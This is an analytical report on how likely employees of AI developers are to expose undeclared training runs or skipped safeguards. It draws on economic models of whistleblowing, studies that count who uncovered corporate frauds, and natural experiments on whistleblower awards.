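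Apollo's terms limit what it can do with information from employees. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo's researchers may speak to, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), and Apollo must send any follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish a finding based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo could therefore investigate an engineer's remark about an undeclared run, but it could not publish the claim on the engineer's word alone.

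The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments covers an embedded evaluator's main job, which is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check is the one most likely to reveal a skipped safeguard. Transluce and OpenAI plan a further assessment in early 2027 of how test results affect decisions to release a model, but a model kept for internal use might never reach a release decision.

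## Economic models of when insiders report

An engineer who knows about a hidden training run has to decide whether to tell anyone. Economists model this decision as a comparison of gains and losses, and have used such models to study how governments should reward whistleblowers and how companies keep them quiet.

### One insider's decision

In the simplest version, an insider reports if

qA + M > rL

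Here A is the award and q is the chance of receiving it. M is the moral value of reporting, measured as the money the insider would give up to see the violation exposed. M can be negative for someone who feels that reporting would betray their colleagues. r is the chance of retaliation, and L is the loss it would cause, including lost pay, lost equity and career damage.

Suppose the engineer has $2 million of equity that the company would cancel on dismissal, and the company is certain to dismiss anyone who reports. Under California's $1 million cap on penalties, a hypothetical award of 30% would pay at most $300,000. Even if payment were certain, the engineer would be $1.7 million worse off, and would report only if M were larger than that. If M were zero, the engineer would report only if the chance of dismissal were below 15%.

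A larger penalty changes the result. The maximum European fine for a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover is about $300 million. A hypothetical 10% award would be $30 million, or $3 million in expectation if the chance of payment is one in ten. That exceeds the lost equity by $1 million.

Many people would still refuse to report, because they value a one-in-ten chance of $30 million at less than a certain $3 million. If the engineer's entire wealth is $3 million, including the equity, reporting brings a 90% chance of ending up with only $1 million. The loss would also come quickly, while the award would come only after the case ended.

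### From one insider to a group

A regulator needs only one person to come forward. If n people know about a violation and each reports independently with probability p, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 2%, the chance is about 55% for 40 people and 18% for 10. It is over 99% for the 300 potential witnesses in the earlier example of a company with 10,000 employees, and about 6% for the three witnesses in the highly automated company of 100.

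These figures are too optimistic if the witnesses' decisions are connected, as they usually will be. Colleagues may share a loyalty to the company or its mission, or a fear of speaking out, for example after seeing the company dismiss someone who did. Suppose that half of all companies are so intimidating that nobody reports, while in the other half each witness reports with a probability of 4%. The average is still 2%, but the chance of a report from a group of 40 falls from 55% to 40%. That chance cannot exceed 50%, however many witnesses there are.

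People may also wait for someone else to act, a problem that game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each witness values exposure at B, one report is enough, and reporting costs the person who does it c, which is less than B. If everyone behaves in the same way, they settle at the point where reporting and waiting are equally attractive. The chance that nobody reports is then

(c/B)^(n/(n − 1))

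If c is half of B, the chance that nobody reports is 25% with two witnesses, 46% with ten and 49% with 40. Adding witnesses makes a report less likely, the opposite of what happens when people decide independently. An award that goes only to the first person to report could counteract this by giving each witness a reason to hurry.

Witnesses may instead be more willing to report if others do too. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models this with a person who could commit offences against several victims. If the punishment is large compared with the benefit of offending, someone who has harmed one victim has more reason to leave the others alone, so a real victim has less reason to expect support from other accusers. In the model, reports then become almost worthless as evidence and offending is common. One remedy is a lighter punishment.

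*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) finds the same problem when witnesses risk retaliation and a court combines their accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offence. Both results apply best to separate offences with separate witnesses, such as a developer skipping one team's safety tests but not another's. Witnesses to a single undeclared training run have all seen the same thing and could back up one another's accounts.

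### Motives and the size of awards

A regulator can try to raise p by increasing the penalty, and with it the award, or by promising to follow up every tip. In *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, Heyes and Kapur (2009) modelled competing psychological theories of why employees report and worked out, for each, how severe penalties should be and how readily the regulator should act on tips. The best policy depended on the employees' motive, but it generally involved neither the maximum penalty nor routinely following up tips, even when following up cost nothing.

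Employees' motives could affect whether they report an AI company. An engineer who wants a clear conscience might report regardless of what the regulator does next. An engineer who wants to prevent harm has no reason to report to a regulator that ignores tips, and might also stay silent if the fine would put hundreds of colleagues out of work. A resentful employee might welcome that fine. In the reporting condition, a higher penalty raises A for everyone, but it may raise M for a resentful employee and lower it for one who is loyal to colleagues.

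In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, Givati (2016) asks how large awards should be and when governments should use them instead of hiring more investigators. In his model, whistleblowers bear a personal cost, and awards can tempt people to make false reports. As the personal cost increases, the optimal award rises over some ranges and falls over others.

One possible reason is the size of the award needed. If reporting costs an insider $200,000, an award slightly above that may be worth paying. If it costs $20 million, a large enough award might exceed the value of the tip, or attract so many false claims that the government does better to offer nothing.

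The relationship between the risk of false reports and the best award also reverses in a later article, *Of snitches and riches* (2018). Givati argues there that a greater chance of a false report succeeding may call for a larger award. A company that expects fines even when it obeys the law has less incentive to obey it, and a larger award could restore that incentive by making it more likely that a real violation leads to a fine. He also argues that the US tax and securities regulators' rules for setting awards ignore the risk of false reports.

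Givati finds that awards are better than investigators when the risk of a false report is small. That risk probably differs among the four hidden training violations. An engineer could hardly invent a three-month run on 64,000 chips, because the regulator could check the power bills and job logs. A claim that a manager skipped a review would be easier to make up.

Awards can also change where insiders report. In Iwasaki (2025), internal reporting lets the company prevent an offence, while reporting to the regulator deters offences through the threat of a penalty. As the award for reporting to the regulator rises, the probability of internal reporting rises to a maximum and then falls to zero. The best award therefore balances prevention against deterrence. If a developer is about to skip a safety test, an internal warning could still get the test done in time, whereas a tip to a regulator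 might arrive after the model was in wide use.

### Paying insiders to stay silent

The company can make offers too. *Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms* (Friebel and Guriev, 2004; published in 2012 as *Whistle-Blowing and Incentives in Firms*) models a chief executive who wants to overstate earnings and sell shares before the truth comes out. Two managers work for the executive, each running a division that produces either 0 or 1. Each manager sees their own division's output but not the other's. If the executive reports a total of 2, a manager whose division produced 0 knows that the report is false and can prove it.

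The manager threatens to go public, and the executive pays for silence. The payment is

γs / (1 − γ(1 − s − l))

where γ is the manager's bargaining power, s is the share of the company that the executive can sell early, and l is the share that the executive must keep until the truth is known. In a numerical example in the paper, γ is 0.5, s is 7.8% and l is zero. The payment then comes to about 7% of the amount by which the executive overstated earnings. Because the company pays it, the executive bears only 7.8% of the cost.

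Friebel and Guriev were mainly interested in how this harms productivity. Managers can collect the payment only when their own division has failed, so they have less reason to work hard. This is part of why each division's chance of success falls from 50% to 31% in the same example.

In their argument, each additional witness also reduces the executive's share of the gain from concealment. With equal bargaining power, one informed manager takes half of the gain. Two managers who bargain separately take a third each and leave the executive a third. If the same calculation is extended to ten witnesses, the executive keeps about 9%. A fraud known to many people may therefore not be worth committing, even if none of them would ever have contacted a regulator.

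The same reasoning applies to legal protection for whistleblowers, which makes the threat to report more credible and so raises the price of silence. Friebel and Guriev expect this to lead to fewer frauds, though each one that still happens does more damage inside the company. Protection could therefore do some good even if the government receives no more tips.

An executive can pay less for silence when information is split up among employees. Friebel and Guriev compare a company whose four units report directly to the executive with one that has two supervisors, each in charge of two units. Without supervisors, the executive can report a total of 3 when the true figure is 0, and no unit knows enough to contradict it. With supervisors, the executive has to pay for silence to report any figure above 2. In an AI company, the technical lead or compliance manager who connects the engineers to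 the lawyers is in a similar position to the supervisors.

The model has limits as a description of AI companies. Its managers cannot share information or win government awards. It also requires both sides to keep their bargain, although a paid-off witness could demand another payment or report anyway.

### Unvested equity

A company can pay insiders to stay silent before any wrongdoing occurs. Friebel and Guriev show that, in their model, a bonus tied to the short-term share price has the same effect as a later bribe, because it gives managers a stake in the company's false report. They also mention other methods, such as promoting potential whistleblowers or overlooking their misconduct so that they have secrets of their own.

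Friebel and Guriev's main example is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its finances. They write that the few attempts to blow the whistle there came from people who had missed out on the stock options. Vice-president Sherron Watkins opened her memo to the chairman by asking whether employees who hadn't got rich could afford to stay. The memo did not reach outsiders until after the collapse.

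Unvested equity is shares or options that employees will own only if they stay for a set time. It discourages reporting partly because employees lose it if they are dismissed, as with the $2 million loss in the first example. If that equity vested evenly over four years, only $500,000 of it would still be unvested after three years, unless the company had made new grants. A former employee who had sold all their shares would have no equity at risk.

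The other deterrent, the loss in value of the engineer's own equity, remains even if the law prevents all retaliation. Suppose that exposure of the undeclared run would reduce the company's value by 20%. The engineer's $2 million of equity would lose $400,000, which is more than the hypothetical Californian award of $300,000. Equity can deter reporting in this way even if the company grants it only to keep its staff.

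Equity gives employees a reason to favor disclosure if they expect the truth to come out before they can sell their shares. In Friebel and Guriev's model, an executive who must hold every share until the truth is known has no reason to lie. An engineer whose shares vest in three years, and who expects the regulator to discover a training violation within one, might prefer the company to declare it now and pay a smaller fine. Equity therefore discourages reporting most effectively when employees think a violation will never come to light, or will come to light only after they have sold.

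The government has an advantage over the company because it needs to persuade only one witness, while the company must keep all of them quiet. If 40 witnesses each had an expected award of $3 million, the company would have to put $120 million at stake to match it.

It could also hire people who are less likely to report. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*, point out that awards may lead employers to choose candidates based on how likely they are to report rather than how productive they are. A higher award could then increase p among existing staff while reducing it among new recruits.

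### Intimidation and the regulator's response

When only a few people know about a violation, promising them anonymity may not protect them. If only three engineers know the true compute figure and inspectors ask for it, the company has a short list of suspects. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019; titled *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* in the 2014 version) analyses how a regulator could still obtain honest reports.

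In AI terms, their model has an executive who decides whether to commit a violation, an insider who sees that decision and tells the regulator whether a violation happened, and a regulator who decides whether to inspect. The executive never sees the insider's message but sees whether the regulator inspects, and can threaten in advance to retaliate against the insider if the regulator does. Retaliating also harms the executive. The insider has no hard evidence, so the regulator has only the insider's word.

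Let σ1 be the chance of an inspection after the insider reports a violation, and σ0 the chance when the insider reports nothing. The ratio

λ = σ1/σ0

measures how much an inspection reveals about what the insider said. Suppose the executive believes that there is a 5% chance that the insider has talked. If λ is 100, an inspection raises that belief to 84%. If λ is 10, it rises only to about 34%.

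A policy of inspecting after every complaint and never otherwise fails completely when an executive can threaten the insider, though it would work if insiders always told the truth. An inspection would prove that the insider had talked, so the executive could threaten severe retaliation if one occurred. The insider would stay silent, no inspection would follow, and the executive would never have to carry out the threat.

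Routine inspections undermine this arrangement. An executive who has threatened to retaliate after any inspection must now sometimes punish an insider who kept quiet, even though retaliating also hurts the executive. An insider who did report can say that the inspectors might have come anyway. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that the best policy in their basic model also leaves some complaints uninvestigated. Lowering σ1 lets the regulator lower σ0 while keeping λ the same, so it inspects fewer innocent companies.

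With the payoffs in one of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's illustrations, the insider can report safely as long as λ is no higher than about 9.7. The best policy is then to inspect after half of complaints and in about 5% of cases without one. The payoffs are invented, so these percentages are not estimates for any industry. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recognise that ignoring complaints could look like protecting the guilty, and suggest that a regulator could investigate all of them. With the same payoffs, it would have to inspect about 10% of the companies that nobody had complained about.

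They offer one real case, which they describe as only suggestive. Until 2004, Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated company accounts only when it received a complaint. It then began to examine 180 to 270 companies a year on its own initiative. Complaints rose from an average of four a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011. A company's auditor, the most likely source of a complaint, could now blame an investigation on routine checks. But accounting standards across Europe were changing over the same period, which could explain some of the increase.

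Intimidation also undermines the headcount formula. Chassang and Padró i Miquel extend their model to several insiders and show that, without routine inspections, the executive can silence all of them by threatening the whole group. Then p is zero, and the number of witnesses makes no difference. A regulator that stops routine inspections therefore loses its tips too.

### Values the models leave open

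None of these models provides a real value for p. With ten witnesses, a p of 0.2% gives a 2% chance of a report, while a p of 10% gives a 65% chance. Both values are compatible with the theories described here.

A regulator cannot infer p from the number of tips it receives, because an absence of tips can mean either that companies are honest or that their staff are afraid to report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that, under any single inspection policy, a given rate of complaints is consistent with any level of wrongdoing.

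They show that a regulator can still learn something by changing its inspection policy. Suppose it doubles both inspection rates, from 20% to 40% after a complaint and from 2% to 4% without one. The ratio λ stays at 10, so an inspection reveals no more about the insider than before. If complaints then fall from 30% of companies to 20%, at least 10% of companies must have stopped breaking the rule. But this test needs many companies, and only a handful of developers train frontier models.

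The expected loss from retaliation is just as uncertain. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite a 2013 survey of American workplaces in which 21% of whistleblowers said they had suffered retaliation. Setting r to 21% would reduce the expected loss on $2 million of equity to $420,000. But that figure covers only people who had reported. Employees who expected severe retaliation may have kept quiet, and their risk could have been much higher.

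## Counts of who uncovered known frauds

Researchers cannot use theory to determine how likely an insider is to report wrongdoing, so they collect frauds that have already come to light and identify who exposed each one. Most of this work concerns corporate fraud, and the closest parallel at an AI developer is a falsified filing.

### Large American companies, 1996–2004

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, began with 2,171 securities-fraud lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004. Law firms sue after almost any sharp fall in a share price, so a serious fraud at a large company was unlikely to escape a suit. The researchers kept only suits against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501. To remove weak cases, they dropped suits that courts dismissed, that settled for less than $3 million, or that didn't concern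 wrongdoing by the company's management. Finally, they screened out companies that had probably settled just to avoid bad publicity. This left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. Strictly speaking, these are alleged frauds, because the companies settled before any verdict.

For each case, Dyck and colleagues searched news archives, which returned about 800 articles on average, to find who first started the process that exposed the fraud. At Enron, for example, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the whistleblower. A law student and at least one of the three researchers classified each case separately, and the researchers reclassified every case a year later. As a check, they looked at share prices around the dates they had chosen and found an average fall of about 20% over two days.

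Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, have good reasons to hide their part in exposing a fraud. Dyck and colleagues therefore credited them if bets against the company had been unusually high in the three months before the fraud was exposed. This rule raised the short sellers' count from 5 cases to 22.

In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's management or board revealed the fraud, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to cases with larger settlements and fines.

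| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
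| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Employees exposed more of these cases than any other group, but still only about one in six, or 12% of all 216. Auditors and the SEC, who have formal duties to check what companies report, together exposed 26, the same number as employees. The media's share is much higher in the weighted column, probably because a journalist gains more from breaking a big scandal than a small one.

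The figures changed somewhat between versions of the study. In the working paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) credited employees with uncovering 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, the media and auditors 14% each, and the SEC 6%. That version used 230 cases, according to a 2007 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Employees led in both versions, but the auditors' share fell by more than three percentage points in the later one, so small differences between groups deserve little weight.

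The employee share may also be too low. Dyck and colleagues credited the media only when a story attributed its information to nobody else, but they could not rule out a secret tip from an employee. If employees had tipped off reporters in half of the 20 media cases, their share would rise from 17% to 24%.

Employees have an advantage because they come across evidence while doing their jobs. Employees and auditors who exposed frauds got most of their information from inside the company, while short sellers and analysts had to piece a fraud together from financial reports and industry trends. Industry regulators sometimes found frauds while using their powers for another purpose. The NBER summary compares appointing an official investigator to searching for a needle in a haystack.

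### Industries where whistleblowers can win awards

The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue over fraud against the US government, in what are called qui tam suits, and usually gives them 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies receive much of their revenue from the government, so their employees have more chances to win these awards than most employees do. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds in their sample (41%), compared with 19 of the 135 in other industries (14%).

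A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.005). It remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for regulated industries, where staff might be more alert to wrongdoing, and for the number of management layers in each industry. They also did not find more frivolous suits in healthcare. Whistleblowers in three settled suits in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

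Still, the result depends on 17 cases. If employees had exposed two fewer, the healthcare figure would have been 29%. Healthcare also differs from other industries in ways that these adjustments may miss. And not every employee who exposed a healthcare fraud was pursuing an award. Weston Smith, the whistleblower at the hospital company HealthSouth, was a vice-president who filed no suit and received a 27-month sentence. Dyck and colleagues list avoiding legal liability as a possible benefit for him.

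The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because the study counts defence contractors among the other industries even though they sell to the government and their employees can bring qui tam suits. If awards encourage reporting at these contractors too, the true effect is larger than the measured gap.

### The fraud examiners' survey

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of them, and internal audit, the next most common method, exposed 15%. External auditors found no more than 3%.

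Many of the people who sent tips did not work for the organisation. Employees sent 55% of tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% were anonymous (some tips had more than one source). Employee tips therefore exposed about 24% of all cases. Even if all vendors and anonymous sources were counted as insiders, insider tips would have exposed only about 34%.

Examiners chose which of their own cases to submit, and ACFE acknowledges that the sample does not represent all occupational fraud. It excludes any fraud that no examiner investigated. It could also overrepresent frauds found through tips if organisations are more likely to call in an examiner after an accusation than after a routine check that has already settled the matter.

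The type of offence is a bigger problem for comparison with AI. About 90% of the cases involved employees stealing or misusing their employer's resources, and only 6% involved false financial statements. The employer is usually the victim of such theft and wants to hear about it. When whistleblowers reported to a person instead of using a hotline or similar channel, they most often went to their direct supervisor (32%). If a developer had deliberately hidden a training run, an engineer who reported it to a supervisor might only be warning the people responsible.

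Frauds by owners and executives also took longer to detect, lasting a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees. If a hidden training run took 23 months to detect, the hypothetical developer's 90-day run would have ended more than a year and a half before it was detected.

### Money recovered under the False Claims Act

Whistleblowers appear most important in the government's figures. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that qui tam (whistleblower) suits produced more than $5.3 billion in settlements and judgments in the year to September 2025. That is about 77% of the $6.888 billion total from all sources reported in *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Set New Record* (Hontos, DeLong and colleagues, 2026).

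The 77% figure is a share of dollars, not of frauds detected, so a few large cases can dominate it. Suppose a government wins $90 million in one case that an employee exposed and $1 million in each of nine cases that auditors found. The employee's case brings in 91% of the money but accounts for 10% of the detections.

The real total is also unevenly distributed. *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, from the American anti-fraud group TAF, notes that it includes a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. That verdict makes up 23% of the year's total, and the government has not yet collected any of the money because the verdict is under appeal. Healthcare as a whole accounts for more than $5.7 billion of the total.

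Counting cases is a different measure that happens to give a similar result. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits during the year, while the government opened 401 investigations, so whistleblowers began 76% of the new matters. But some of those suits will fail, and others may concern conduct that officials already suspected. A person must file a suit to claim an award, so the number of filings reflects a legal step as well as discoveries. Dividing the year's recoveries by its filings would not give a success rate, because much of the money comes from suits filed in earlier years.

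The False Claims Act also covers only people who cheat the government out of money, and a developer that hides a training run may not have received any government money.

### The missing denominator

All these counts start with frauds that somebody discovered. To learn how many violations insiders expose, a regulator also needs to know how many there were, including those that remain hidden. If s is the insiders' share of detected violations and d is the share of all violations that anyone detects, then

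share of all violations exposed by insiders = s × d

The counts estimate s, the share of detected cases that insiders exposed. If s is 17%, insiders expose about 15% of all violations when d, the share of violations that are detected, is 90%, but under 2% when d is 10%.

One group's share can also fall because another group has become better at finding fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave whistleblowers new protections and auditors new duties. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 21 of 114 frauds that ended before the Act (18%) and 5 of 38 that ended after it (13%). This drop may not mean that the protections failed, because auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period. With the auditors' cases left out, the employee share fell only from about 20% to 17%, and one more employee case after the Act would have erased that difference.

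The most serious problem with these counts arises when frauds differ in how visible they are. Insiders can account for a small share of known cases even when the regulator depends on them entirely to detect some kinds of violation. Suppose there are 50 violations that outsiders can see and 50 that only insiders can. If outsiders catch 60% of the first group and insiders report 10% of the second, outsiders uncover 30 cases and insiders uncover five. Insiders then account for only 14% of the 35 known cases, although no one else could have reported the second group, and 45 of the violations in that group stay hidden.

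### Estimating undetected fraud from the fall of Arthur Andersen

Nobody can count hidden frauds directly, but a sudden increase in scrutiny may reveal some of them. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, as an example of such an increase. About a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After Enron's fraud emerged, these companies had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems. Journalists and short sellers also searched these companies for the next scandal.

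The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that before the collapse, Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies. If p is the proportion of companies committing fraud, it is the same in both groups. The second is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, while other companies faced the normal detection rate, d. Then

fraud revealed at other companies ÷ fraud revealed at Andersen clients = (p × d) ÷ (p × 1) = d

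The unknown p cancels out, leaving a ratio of two figures that researchers can observe.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The estimated detection rate depended on the type of misconduct:

| Measure of misconduct | Cases | Estimated detection rate |
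|---|---|---|
| Securities frauds that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Corrections to accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities-fraud lawsuits of all kinds | 63 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement actions | 59 | 52% |

Their preferred estimate combines the first two measures, because new auditors were most likely to find false accounts. It puts the detection rate for corporate fraud at 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). Applying this rate to the lawsuits, Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10% of large listed companies were committing securities fraud in an average year (interval 7% to 14%).

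The number of cases behind the first estimate is small. The 29% figure implies that seven of the 21 frauds were at former Andersen clients and 14 at other companies:

(14 ÷ 2,404) ÷ (7 ÷ 353) ≈ 0.29

If one of those frauds had been at a company in the other group, the estimate would have been 24% or 37%. The corrections to accounts give a more stable figure, but a correction does not prove that anyone intended to deceive.

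The confidence interval is also valid only if both assumptions hold. The second is almost certainly too strong, since even a suspicious new auditor will miss something. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80% of the fraud at Andersen's clients, the normal detection rate would be 80% of 33%, or about 27%. Greater scrutiny of all companies after Enron would also make the method understate how much fraud normally stays hidden. For both reasons, Dyck and colleagues treat one-third as an upper limit on the normal detection rate.

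If the first assumption is false, the error could go the other way. If Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, their extra frauds would look like the result of extra scrutiny. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of misconduct for 1998–2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They also repeated the calculation for 2004–2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no statistically significant difference. That second test was less conclusive for lawsuits, where the ratio was 0.63 and the 53 cases were too few to rule out either no difference or a fairly large one.

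Dyck, Morse and Zingales have changed their estimate over time. In an earlier draft (2014), they calculated that only a quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven large companies was committing fraud. Estimates from other methods vary even more. Dyck and colleagues cite a model by Zakolyukina in which 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and the chance of detection is 6%, though the model covers milder misconduct than securities fraud.

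Employees revealed 12% of known frauds, and if known frauds are a third of the total, they revealed about 4% of all frauds. This estimate is crude because it combines two studies with different scopes. The one-third figure comes mainly from accounting misconduct, and the 12% from securities fraud in general. The estimate also leaves out employees who were about to speak when a newspaper or auditor exposed the fraud first. So T in the earlier formula, the chance that an insider's tip would expose a fraud if nobody else did, must be higher than 4% by an unknown amount.

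### What the counts imply for AI training

Many of the people who exposed corporate frauds would have little to examine during a training run. Analysts and short sellers study published accounts. Some AI developers are part of listed companies, but their accounts would barely reflect a skipped safety test or a false utilisation figure. A model still in training has no customers who could notice a problem. Financial auditors check what a company spent on chips, but have no duty to ask whether a run crossed a compute threshold.

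Removing these groups from the 152 cases gives a rough sense of the effect. Excluding analysts, short sellers, shareholders, clients, competitors and law firms leaves 92 cases, and excluding auditors as well leaves 76. Employees exposed 26 of those 76, which raises their share from 17% to 34%. If the journalists also depended on employees for their information, as they probably would when reporting on a secret training run, the share would be 61%.

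But employees in this exercise report no more frauds than before. Their share doubles because half of the original exposures have disappeared. Some of those frauds might have come to light later some other way, but many would have stayed hidden, adding to the two-thirds that already were. Insiders could account for nearly every known training violation and still reveal only a small fraction of those that occur.

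Industry regulators could be an exception, since they found 13% of the corporate cases, some of them by accident. An official inspecting a data centre's power supply might notice an undeclared computing load but, as with technical monitoring, would learn little about skipped safeguards. Skipped safeguards also have no close equivalent in any of the counts. Theft leaves someone short of money and accounting fraud eventually hurts investors, but a missing safety test may harm nobody for years, so nobody outside the company may have a reason to look.

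The Arthur Andersen method is unlikely to provide an estimate of the total number of AI training violations, including undetected ones. It needed more than 2,700 companies, and even then one of its estimates depended on where a single fraud occurred. The method relies on some companies facing extra scrutiny before others, and embedded evaluators do create that difference among frontier developers. But if evaluators found two violations at one developer and nobody found any at its only comparable rival, the formula would give a normal detection rate of zero, and nobody could tell whether the rival was honest or had not been caught.

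## Natural experiments on rewards and retaliation costs

Researchers use natural experiments to estimate whether a larger award or better job protection would bring more violations to light, since counts of known frauds cannot show this. A natural experiment is a change in law or circumstances that affected some people but not similar others, for reasons unrelated to their conduct. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any new difference between them afterwards is the effect of the change.

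### Telling detection from deterrence

An award can improve detection by leading insiders to expose a larger share of violations. It can also deter managers from committing them. Regulators see only the cases that come to light, and better detection raises that number while deterrence lowers it.

Suppose companies commit 100 violations a year and the regulator learns of 20% of them. A new award raises the detection rate to 30%. If companies commit as many violations as before, the regulator will see 30 cases instead of 20. If the award deters companies and violations fall to 67, the regulator will still see about 20 cases and may conclude that the award did nothing. If violations fall to 50, the regulator will see only 15 cases, and the award will look like a failure even though violations have halved.

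Researchers can separate deterrence from detection by measuring misconduct with data that exist whether or not anyone is caught, such as insurance claims or published accounts. They can also look only at violations that companies committed before the award existed. The award cannot deter violations that have already happened, so any rise in their discovery must come from detection. Dyck and colleagues used similar reasoning in their Arthur Andersen study, counting only misconduct that began before the extra scrutiny did.

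### Larger awards for qui tam suits

American appeals courts sometimes interpret the same law differently, so two people with equally good evidence of fraud can expect different payments depending on where they sue. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, used three rulings that made suits under the False Claims Act more valuable in some parts of the country:

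- In 1994, the Ninth Circuit stopped the Justice Department from blocking settlements in cases it had not joined, which gave whistleblowers more room to bargain.
- In 2002, the Eighth Circuit allowed damages above the amount in the original complaint.
- After a 2007 verdict, the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the damages.

Each ruling binds only the district courts in its own circuit. Dey and colleagues compared those courts with the others, before and after each ruling, using 5,138 suits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012. The affected courts received 6.9% more suits. An average district received about three a year, so the increase was roughly one extra suit per district every five years.

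The extra suits seem to have had some merit. The Justice Department's investigations, which lasted 409 days on average, became 36.5% longer. The share of suits that the department joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%. If larger awards had mainly attracted baseless claims, officials would probably have dropped those claims quickly. The increase in filings may understate the effect on detection, because the rulings may also have deterred fraud, which would have reduced the number of suits.

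With only three rulings, an unrelated event in one circuit could distort the comparison. The Ninth Circuit's ruling also gave the Justice Department its own reason to join more cases, because joining was now the only way to influence a settlement. To check whether officials had simply become more active, Dey and colleagues looked at cases the department began itself and found smaller effects. But the department never has to decide whether to join a case it started, so this check can't fully explain the rise in cases it joined. Across American states, larger rewards for qui tam suits had no effect on the number or overall quality of cases, though the cases lasted longer.

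Dey and colleagues found no sign that awards lead employees to go straight to the government instead of warning their employer, as critics fear and as happens in Iwasaki's model. The proportion of employees' suits that began with an internal complaint stayed about the same, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a fall of more than about 1.5 percentage points. However, the researchers could not see internal complaints that never led to a suit, and the rulings they studied changed the expected award in a system that already offered awards. A programme that gave AI staff their first chance of a multimillion-dollar award might have a larger effect on where they report.

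### Dodd-Frank and accounting fraud

In 2011, the SEC began paying awards under the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law passed the year before. Whistleblowers can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties the SEC collects. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?* reports more than 4,200 tips in the 2016 fiscal year, and awards totalling more than $111 million to 34 people since the programme began. These figures show that people use the programme but don't measure how much fraud it prevents.

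The Dodd–Frank whistleblower law applied to all listed American companies at almost the same time, so there was no obvious comparison group. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, found one by looking at who owned the companies' shares. Some states have their own False Claims Acts, which can reward people who report accounting fraud at a company in which the state's pension fund has invested. Companies with such investors in 2008–2010 already faced whistleblowers who could win awards. Other companies first faced this threat in 2011, so if awards deter fraud, fraud should have fallen more at those companies.

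Berger and Lee measured fraud risk with the F-score, which uses figures in a company's accounts to estimate how likely it is to have misstated them. After Dodd-Frank took effect, scores fell by up to 22% at the newly exposed companies, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*. In her earlier dissertation, Lee studied the adoption of the state laws themselves between 1987 and 2010 and estimated that exposure to them reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. Wiedman and Zhu used unusual accruals (the gap between reported profit and cash received) as their warning sign and also concluded that the programme deterred aggressive financial reporting (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting*, 2018).

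A weakness of this evidence is its measure of fraud. An F-score is suitable for studying deterrence because it does not depend on anyone catching the company, but it is only a prediction of fraud. Managers who learned to falsify their accounts less conspicuously would also lower their scores. State pension funds don't choose investments at random, so the two groups of companies may also have recovered differently from the 2008 financial crisis.

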